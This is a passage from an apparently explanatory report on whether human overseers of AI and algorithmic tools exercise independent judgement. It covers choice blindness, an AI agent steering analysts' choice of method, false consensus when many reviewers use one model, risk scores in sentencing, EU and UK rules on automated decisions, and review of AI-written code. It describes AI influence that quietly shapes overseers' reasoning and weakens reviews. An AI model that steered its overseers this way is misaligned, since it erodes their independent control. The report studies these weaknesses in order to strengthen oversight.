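Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware that something affected their response. They proposed that people often explain a response by judging what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by observing the cause. On this view, an analyst asked about yield per hectare would look for a plausible reason to choose it, and the agent had recently supplied one.

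Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that people sometimes explain choices they did not make. Participants saw two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. In some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, showed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons anyway. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

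According to the British Psychological Society, these reasons were as emotionally engaged, detailed and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices. Someone interviewing an overseer would normally rely on these same signs. In a follow-up study, *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just picked. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

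The analysts' case is less extreme, because they really had made the choices they defended. They are more like the estate agents in a study that *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes. When valuing a house, the agents anchored on its list price as heavily as students did, but largely denied it. They presumably could have valued a house without a list price, so their expertise was real, but it didn't make them aware of what had influenced their valuation.

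The psychologists Ericsson and Simon disputed Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism about introspection and defended reports that people give while working on a task. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, uses this dispute to illustrate how polarised views of introspection had become. Explanations given after a task are more prone to error, because people forget some of what they thought and make up some of the rest. This gives anyone testing an overseer good grounds to collect the overseer's reasons early.

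### What a stricter test would record

A stricter test would use cognitive forcing, with overseers recording both their answers and their reasons before they see the AI's output. Those reasons can't have come from that output, though they may still reflect habits the overseers learned from using the AI for years.

The overseer should do this for each choice that could change the result, because the agent influenced the cooperative's decision mostly through the method. This can be hard, because an analyst may not realise that weighting the farms is a choice until the agent has already weighted them. Someone could list the choices in advance. Alternatively, the agent could stop at each choice and ask for the analyst's view before giving its own, which is one of the remedies Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest, but the AI would still determine which choices the analyst considers.

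People may still drop the answer they wrote down, as in the heart-sound study, but the change becomes visible. If an analyst switches from one measure to the other, the record can include what changed their mind, and a colleague can judge whether it was new information or just a confident argument. A blank entry is also useful, because it shows that the analyst had no view of their own before seeing the AI's suggestion.

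Another suggestion is for the agent to give the best case for both options. This should reduce steering, but an analyst who repeats the better of two AI-written arguments is still taking reasons from the AI. Asking the analyst to explain, without the agent's help, why a competent colleague might choose differently would be more informative. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under the alternatives.

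The agent could help with that part by running every version of the analysis. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent that has written the code for one can run the other 15 with little extra work. If the service passes the board's threshold in 15 of the 16, it hardly matters who chose the method. If it passes in only eight, the board needs to know that before it decides, and would not learn it from an analyst's polished defence of a single version. An employer could also measure the agent's influence directly by randomising some of its recommendations, as this experiment did.

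### Several approvals from one AI

Suppose five analysts at different organisations study the same question and all choose the same method. If they worked independently and experts were evenly split between two methods, all five would pick the same one only about 6% of the time. Unanimity among independent analysts would therefore be good evidence that experts aren't evenly split.

Now suppose all five use an agent that favours the first method, and each follows it 86% of the time. All five will choose that method in 0.86⁵, or about 47%, of cases, even though their own views are still evenly split. Anyone who reads the five reports will see a consensus, and may not know that the analysts used the same agent, because most of the reports won't mention it.

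A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much such agreement is worth. If n judgements have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is about as reliable as the average of this many independent judgements:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

When the agent's preference is effectively a coin flip shared by all the analysts, the correlation between any two of them is 0.72², or about 0.52. Five analysts are then equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to fewer than two. These figures are probably too high, because the formula accounts for the shared noise but not for how little of each analyst's own view remains in their judgment.

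If an AI makes 50 mistakes and two reviewers each catch 80% of them independently, two mistakes on average get past both. If the same persuasive explanation misleads both reviewers in the same cases, ten get past both, because the second review catches nothing the first missed.

People may not correct for this unprompted. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in an experiment that radiologists treated their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. A manager who counts signatures could easily make a similar mistake. IT之家 reports that researchers warned that many teams using one model with the same default preference could produce a false consensus, which could make AI safety reviews less independent.

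This problem is more serious when the AI's preferences are more uniform. The agent's defaults barely varied on the farming task, but on a question about immigration and social policy, 20 separate runs of coding agents varied in method at least as much as teams of human researchers had. Where the defaults vary, different analysts will get different advice, so their agreement is stronger evidence. Using models from different companies might also help, if their preferences differ.

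An organisation that wants an independent second opinion will often get more from one reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's output than from several more who have. That reviewer can make the four choices of method from the case file and leave the calculations to the agent. They then don't need to write any code, which they may do worse without the agent, as the 11 analysts who worked without it did.

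## Courts and public authorities: may a score decide the case?

Judges and officials usually have to give reasons for their decisions, and the people affected can often appeal. In many US courts, a judge deciding on bail or a sentence sees a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The score does little harm if the judge would have reached the same decision for the same reasons without it, but otherwise it may have determined whether the defendant goes to jail.

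### What the judge sees

Dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for decisions about release before trial. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local formula converts these into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that the judge gets the scores, the nine inputs, the past events behind them and the recommendation. The weights are public, so a judge could work out the scores by hand.

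COMPAS, a commercial tool that some courts use in sentencing, is harder to inspect because the company that sells it treats the weights as a trade secret. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it uses answers to 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail. Its scores run from 1 to 10, with 1–4 labelled low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high.

Both tools compare a defendant with a group. A 30% risk means about 30 in 100 people with similar records would be arrested again, but it doesn't show whether this defendant would be one of the 30.

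### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report included a COMPAS bar chart with high scores for all three kinds of risk. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

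In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument that he couldn't challenge a score whose workings were secret, partly because he could check the 21 answers about his record that the COMPAS report listed. A defendant can use such a list to correct the number of arrests, but without the weights he can't show that the tool gave an accurate count too much importance.

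The judges couldn't reconstruct the score either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". The court had refused to let the company file a brief about the tool.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but imposed limits:

- They may not use the scores to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
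- The scores may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.
- The judge must explain other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed".
- The report must carry written cautions, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and that some studies suggest racial disparities.

The legal duty to explain other factors requires the judge to justify the sentence independently of the score, but not to show that they would have chosen the same sentence without it.

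In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The distinction is reasonable, but a transcript rarely shows whether a judge considered the score or relied on it. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica (*State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*) that, all things being equal, a high score would make a minimum sentence much less likely.

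### Can a judge add the reasons afterwards?

After Loomis challenged his sentence, the trial judge said that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight.

The judge's other reasons, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, were already in the sentencing transcript, so he hadn't invented them later. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The sentence therefore probably had an independent justification. The judge's later statement added only a claim about what he would have done without COMPAS, and the coin-flip experiment with analysts is a good reason to doubt such claims, even sincere ones.

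Even when a judge gives reasons at the time of the decision, the score may already have influenced the outcome. Suppose a file shows 12 arrests, a steady job and a guilty plea. A judge who sees a high score can cite the arrests and choose prison, while the same judge, seeing a low score, can cite the job and the plea and choose probation. Because the judge can cite relevant factors either way, the rule identifies a judge who has no reason except the score, but not one whose decision the score changed.

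The other factors may not be independent of the score. The trial judge said that the risk assessment "reinforced" what Loomis's record and crimes suggested. But COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so a judge who treats a high score as confirming a bad record is partly counting the same arrests twice.

A court could test its judges more strictly by using cognitive forcing or by giving other judges a sample of files without the scores. It could also compare the sentences of offenders who score 7 and 8 on COMPAS. These groups should differ only slightly, but the tool labels the first medium risk and the second high risk. If sentences jump between 7 and 8, the label is probably affecting them, whatever reasons the judges give. This comparison couldn't show whether the score changed a particular defendant's sentence, but it could show whether a court system's limits on using scores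 work.

### Can people make the prediction themselves?

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants, which gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants predicted who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS.

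On this evidence, a judge could probably predict about as well without COMPAS. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that several commentators have cited the study to argue that these tools are no more accurate than lay people. This matters at trial because a US court may exclude expert testimony that only tells lay people what they could work out themselves.

But the experiment made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only a few relevant facts, and learned after each prediction whether they were right. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got almost the same result, but people did worse than the tools on three other datasets. In one, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested for a violent crime, and only 11% were. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people who got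 feedback 83%, and people who didn't only 60%. They overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them how rare these arrests were.

Someone who predicted that nobody would be arrested would also be right 89% of the time, so ranking defendants by risk is a better test than accuracy. In another dataset, the half of defendants whom people ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 74% for an established tool and about 50% for a half picked at random.

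Judges have more experience than these participants and know more about each case. But they also have to sort through irrelevant information, and they rarely learn how their predictions turned out.

### Why a correct prediction is hard to recognise

A second judge can read the same file and make a prediction without the score, but it is much harder to establish whether either prediction was right.

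One obstacle is that courts see only what happens to the people they release. Suppose a judge jails 40 of 100 defendants and releases 60, and 12 of those 60 are arrested again. If the judge had released everyone, anywhere from 12 to 52 could have been arrested again. If the score recommended releasing 20 of the 40 jailed defendants, nobody can count how many of those recommendations were wrong. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

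Even when a defendant goes free, one outcome can't show that a risk estimate was wrong. A 20% estimate may still have been correct if the defendant commits a crime, and it takes the outcomes of many similar defendants to show that it was too low. The records can also be misleading, because many crimes never lead to an arrest and arrests depend partly on where the police look. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) place more confidence in studies of outcomes such as missed court dates.

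A prediction also doesn't settle what the judge should do. Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 30% risk of another arrest, but disagree about whether this justifies jail. In sentencing, they may also consider punishment and deterrence, which the tools don't measure. If one judge reproduces a colleague's decision, their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that either of them was right.

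### What happened when judges saw the scores

The best evidence comes from trials that randomized whether the judge saw a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) described one in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first real-world trial of its kind. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed its interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. In June 2026, Imai and colleagues published the newest results, from four counties in Utah. Both trials used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

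| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Decision made | At a hearing | From a paper file |
| Agreement with the PSA when the judge didn't see it | 70% | about 42% |
| Agreement with the PSA when the judge saw it | 76% | about 48% |

The Dane County judge agreed with the PSA in 76% of cases when shown it, and would have agreed in 70% without seeing it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) suggests that the PSA swayed about one decision in 18. The 76% alone doesn't show how much the judge relied on the PSA, so an organisation that wants to know how much its overseers depend on a tool needs some cases in which they don't see it.

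In Dane County, seeing the PSA did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Following the PSA in every case would probably have been worse, because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate this without knowing what would have happened in every case, because random assignment made the cases with and without the PSA comparable.

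The Utah judges' decisions were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges granted it in about 20% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 28% after seeing it. Whether the change was an improvement depends on values. The more harm Imai and colleagues attributed to cash bail itself, the more often they found that decisions made with the PSA were better. Under some assumptions, the data didn't show which was better.

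Utah's procedure is well suited to testing whether a decision can be reproduced. The judges decided from the charges, a one- or two-paragraph sworn account from an officer, and whatever they found in an online search of criminal records. The researchers obtained all of this, so they could in principle have given the same file to another judge. At a live hearing, some of what influences the judge, such as the defendant's manner, never enters the file.

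Other studies also found limited effects:

- In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who didn't, but did worse than the score alone. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the scores also affected predictions about high-risk defendants differently by race.
- In Virginia, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, according to a study by Stevenson and Doleac that *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes. But judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not appear.
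- RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that judges frequently ignore the tools' recommendations, so the tools have done little to reduce cash bail and detention.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. This differs importantly from the experiments with doctors and analysts. Judges have long experience of deciding these cases alone, and the scores come without an argument that a judge could adopt. A tool that wrote a persuasive draft judgment might influence them much more.

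Frequent overrides don't necessarily improve decisions, though. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it and others did worse. Those who did better were less likely to release people with violent charges or other aggravating circumstances, while those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. Only some of the judges seem to have known which extra information mattered.

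### The case for scores

An unaided judge can be a poor standard for evaluating a tool. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites evidence that some bail judges systematically impose stricter conditions than others in comparable cases. Studies of asylum decisions have found extreme differences between judges with randomly assigned cases. If two judges would decide a case differently, at least one of them will fail to reproduce any given decision, even though that judge may be right.

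The strongest evidence for scores comes from a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained an algorithm to predict who would miss court, and found that judges released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not just more of the riskiest defendants. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people on minor charges and treated some low-risk people on serious charges as dangerous.

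In simulations, the algorithm's recommendations could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7%, or cut jailing by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, presumably because it kept what they had in common and dropped some of the inconsistency. A court that asked its judges to reproduce one another's decisions by hand would bring that inconsistency back.

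These gains are simulated, and they come from a more sophisticated model than most courts use. The PSA did worse than the judge in Dane County, so good results from one algorithm don't justify deferring to another. Still, the simulated gains are a strong objection to treating an unaided decision as correct just because a person made it.

Removing the score does not make a judge independent either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which bail judges said they considered many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Such a judge could pass a test that removed only the AI's output. A court that wants to know whether its judges can decide from the case itself should also remove the prosecutor's recommendation from the test file. Where it can observe outcomes, such as missed court dates, it should compare the judges' decisions with those outcomes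 as well as with each other.

### What European and British rules require

European and British law has several rules on decisions people make with the help of a machine. Some require only that a person be present, others require that the person be able to override the machine, and a few come close to requiring independent judgement.

| Rule | Presence | Power to override | Independent judgement |
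|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, as regulators read it | Partly |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act, biometric matches | Two people | Yes | Separate checking |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | On request | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |
| *Tameside* duty | A responsible decision-maker | Assumed | An adequately informed decision |

#### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

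Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for certain contracts, for decisions that a law authorises and for explicit consent. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and prosecutors.

The word "solely" leaves the loophole that Green's survey of policies described, but European regulators have closed much of it. AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, cites their guidelines, which require oversight to be more than a "token gesture" and reviewers to consider all the relevant data. If reviewers cannot decide that other information matters, AP warns, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one of its examples,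 an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but a reviewer can see that the worker had a dentist's appointment, which gives the reviewer a reason that did not come from the algorithm.

AP also recognises that the power to override may not be enough. In its example, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but begins to doubt this because an algorithm has given the applicant a score of 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer may find it hard to defend an impression against a precise number. Making people explain only their overrides, as the Home Office does with its IPIC tool, would add to the pressure to agree.

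The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned her down, a customer asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. Without this ruling, the customer could have been stuck between a lender that couldn't explain the score and an agency that denied making the decision.

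Under this ruling, a score can count as the decision even when a person acts at the end of the process. Baum and Laux note that whether a given score legally counts as a decision is still a question of interpretation. The court didn't set a threshold for "strongly", and the Dane County trial shows that the rate of agreement alone can't supply one. A lender could learn more about the score's influence by withholding it from staff in a random sample of applications and comparing the results.

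#### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act treats many systems for courts, police, public benefits and credit scoring as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits and overriding their output. Baum and Laux point out that this differs from merely having a person in the decision chain, which is what many readers think Article 22 of the GDPR requires. But someone can know a system's limits, be aware of automation bias and have a working override button, and still be unable to decide the case.

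Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, which removes the safeguard in some of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

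Requiring reviewers to work "separately" should stop one from copying the other, but both may still start from the match the machine proposed. They would then be checking the match rather than reproducing it, and a resemblance that caused the machine to make a wrong match could mislead them both. A stronger procedure would give each reviewer the original image and several possible faces, without revealing which one the machine had picked.

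Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply in these areas from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027.

Since February 2025, another part of the Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts". The word "already" makes this exception closer to independent justification than anything in Article 14, because the assessor must have evidence before the tool adds to it.

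#### The UK's Article 22C and the duty to inquire

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may make many such decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

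Article 22C therefore allows human review to wait until the machine has decided and someone asks for it. It doesn't require the reviewer to be able to decide the case, or to look at it before seeing the machine's decision. People who don't know that anything went wrong may never ask. For those who do, the safeguard's value depends on whether the reviewer reopens the file or just confirms that the system ran correctly.

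Public authorities in England and Wales also have an older, general duty to inform themselves properly before making a decision. In 1976, the House of Lords ruled that the education secretary could not force Tameside council to carry out a plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI in local decision making*, applies this duty to councils that use AI, and warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where key inputs came from or whether they were relevant and reliable.

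The *Tameside* duty comes closer to requiring independent judgement than Article 22C does, because it concerns what the decision-maker knew when deciding. But it is a modest standard. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* places it within the law on rationality, under which judges ask whether the authority's inquiries were reasonable, not whether they would have inquired further themselves. In a simple case, a benefits officer might satisfy it by reading a summary and a score.

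English courts are also wary of reasons that appear late. In *Ermakov*, a 1995 housing case, the Court of Appeal refused to let a council defend its decision with reasons that differed from those in its original letter. So a council that turned someone down because of a score couldn't easily save the decision in court by finding better reasons afterward. But if an officer sees the score first, then searches the file for reasons to support it and puts them in the original letter, this rule won't expose what happened.

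## Reviewing software that an AI wrote

Reviewers can often check code that they couldn't have written, because they can run it and see what it does. This makes software a more favourable case for human oversight than a decision to jail a defendant, where the judge can't find out whether the defendant would have committed another crime if released.

In most software teams, a developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which shows the lines to add or delete. Automated tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A colleague then reads the change, asks questions or requests corrections, and approves it. Merging then adds the change to the shared code. When an AI agent writes the code, the developer who gave it the task often becomes the first reviewer, and a colleague may be the second.

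### More code for each reviewer

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the AI's code. Google is not unusual, since DX's *AI in engineering* put AI's share of merged code at more than half in the second quarter of 2026.

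Pull requests have also grown. In DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, the median went from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, so reviewers typically have more to read in each one. They may also get more pull requests, since developers who use AI daily merge a median of 2.4 a week and non-users 1.5, though the daily users may have been more productive even without AI.

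It is less clear whether reviewers take more time. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from over 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. But LinearB, which sells software for engineering managers, found that AI-assisted changes got through review in 3.2 hours and unassisted ones in 4.2, even though the AI-assisted changes were larger. The two datasets may use different definitions of review time.

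### A function that fails on a leap day

Suppose a company sells annual subscriptions and asks an AI for a function that takes a start date and returns the renewal date. Under the specification, a subscription renews on the same date the following year. The AI writes one line of Python, `start.replace(year=start.year + 1)`, which keeps the day and month and adds one to the year. It also writes tests for subscriptions that start on 15 March, 30 June and 31 December, and all three pass. But if a customer subscribes on 29 February 2028, the function tries to create the date 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist, and the program crashes.

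More tests of the same kind probably wouldn't help. The calendar repeats every 400 years, and only 97 of the 146,097 dates in that period are leap days. A hundred random start dates would include a leap day only about 6% of the time.

A reviewer could try to reproduce the function by writing it without looking at the AI's version. If the reviewer's version adds 365 days to the start date, the two versions give different results on 366 of the 1,461 start dates from 2025 to 2028. One of these is the leap day, when the AI's version crashes. On the other 365, the reviewer's version is wrong. For example, it gives 14 March 2028 for a start date of 15 March 2027, because a leap day falls in between. Comparing the versions reveals both mistakes, but a reviewer who trusted their own version would have replaced a rare bug with a common one. If the reviewer had written the same line as the AI, the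 results would have matched on every date and the comparison would have missed the bug.

Another reviewer might explain the code line by line, saying that it keeps the day and month and adds a year. This only translates the code into English. To justify the code independently, they have to explain why it works for every start date, and in doing so they may realise that 29 February doesn't exist in most years.

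A third approach is to write tests from the specification before reading the code, because someone who has just read the code may anchor on the cases it handles. The reviewer lists dates that might cause trouble, such as the ends of months and leap days, and writes down the right answer for each. For 29 February, they find that the specification allows renewal on either 28 February or 1 March, so someone responsible for subscriptions has to choose. The AI's code fails the test whichever date they pick. The reviewer can check the function this way without knowing how to write it.

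### Why checking is enough for most code

Reviewers have never had to rewrite their colleagues' code to approve it, and there is little reason to require this when the author is an AI. Rewriting everything would use up the time that the AI saved. It would also add the reviewer's own mistakes, as the 365 wrong dates show. A test that a person wrote from the specification provides evidence that doesn't come from the AI, and a computer can rerun it after every later change. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, note that a narrow coding agent with tests and a record of its changes may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that operates an online account by clicking.

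There is some evidence that ordinary checks work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the merged changes that introduced them, and found that agents' changes were slightly less likely than people's to contain a bug. But these changes had all passed review, and LinearB reports that developers merge only 32.7% of AI pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. The low bug rate may therefore be largely due to reviewers rejecting the rest.

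However, an AI that forgets about leap days when it writes a function may well forget them again when it writes the tests. Its tests then show only that the code does what the AI expected. A formal proof has a similar limit, since it can only establish that the code meets its specification.

Unstated requirements make it hard even for researchers who study errors in code to judge whether a change is wrong. Shen and colleagues collected 55 AI-written changes to Django, a popular tool for building websites. All 55 had passed a benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed them as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. For 32 of them, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. A reviewer who approved one of those 32 hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

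Some choices can't be checked by testing because they have no single right answer. If the company decides that leap-day subscriptions renew on 28 February in non-leap years, the program could calculate each renewal from the previous one or from the original start date. With the first method, a customer who joined on 29 February 2028 will always renew on 28 February. With the second, they return to 29 February in 2032. Both methods are reasonable, and a developer who accepts the AI's choice may not notice that there was a choice to make, like the analysts whose agent picked their methods by coin flip.

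Security flaws are even harder to find, because tests usually check that a program does what it should, not that it does nothing else. The subscription page might show each customer the right renewal date, but also show it to anyone who types that customer's number into the address bar. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

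### How well people understand code they didn't write

In the most recent experiment, reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with an AI chatbot. For a third task, they read the description but wrote no code. The researchers then planted four errors in each piece the participants had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task.

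| Code | Planted errors found | Average time per error found | Share of reported errors that weren't errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 37 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 60 seconds | 3.4% |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds | 12.7% |

The last row is closest to the position of a colleague who reviews someone else's change. A developer who has worked with the AI on the code is in a much better position than that colleague, though not as good as if they had written it alone. But the experiment may overstate how well authors find errors in their own code. The researchers planted the errors after the participants had finished, so anyone who remembered the original could spot the difference. Participants said they had recognised 59% of the errors they found in code they had written alone this way. Memory helps much less with a mistake that was there from the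 start, because the author remembers it as correct.

Working with the AI cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15. Participants don't seem to have used the saved time for extra checks, since they ran tests about as often in both conditions. Ten said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done", and called the result a problem for their future self.

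*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether people can explain AI-written code they have accepted. In the study, 54 computer science students built a website for a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files directly, while others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Afterwards, the students answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular piece was for. Students who used the agent built more accurate websites but scored much lower on the questions.

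How they reviewed the agent's edits seemed to matter. Those who accepted edits one file at a time got 78% of the questions right, and those who let edits through automatically got 62%. These groups had only seven and six people, and the careful reviewers had also done better on a quiz before the task. Even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average. But half the questions tested memory of what the code contained, which a reviewer can look up. When the students had to extend their websites without the agent, those who had used it earlier did about as well as the others, because their better starting code made up for their weaker understanding.

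A popular proposal is to have reviewers read something shorter than the code, such as AI-written assertions, which state what must be true of the code's results. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a function with an assertion and asked whether it was correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. In the terms used earlier, their catch rate was 49% and their false override rate was 26%, so an approval made the odds that an assertion was wrong only 31% lower.

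One function returned the items common to two lists. The incorrect assertion about it failed when the first list contained a duplicate, and only 10% of participants who saw the assertion realised it was wrong. Written explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, even when they were correct, and incomplete ones made people more confident. Older models wrote these assertions. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes won't necessarily be easier to spot.

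Some developers approve AI-written code knowing that they don't understand it. In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers described accepting code before they could explain or safely modify it, which researchers call comprehension debt. One said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code." Teams kept going because the code worked, and some later had the AI maintain it.

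### What programmers learn when AI helps

Reviewers need skills they have traditionally learned by writing code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still learn these skills when an AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

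The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. A likely reason is that people without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent several minutes writing questions for the assistant.

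Results within the AI group varied with how people used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Wrote some code, then left the rest to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
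| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have already been keener to learn. Still, the people who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, which is worth it if the questions did help.

The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap lasts, or whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. The participants used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because they demand less thought from the user.

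### How agents wear down their overseers

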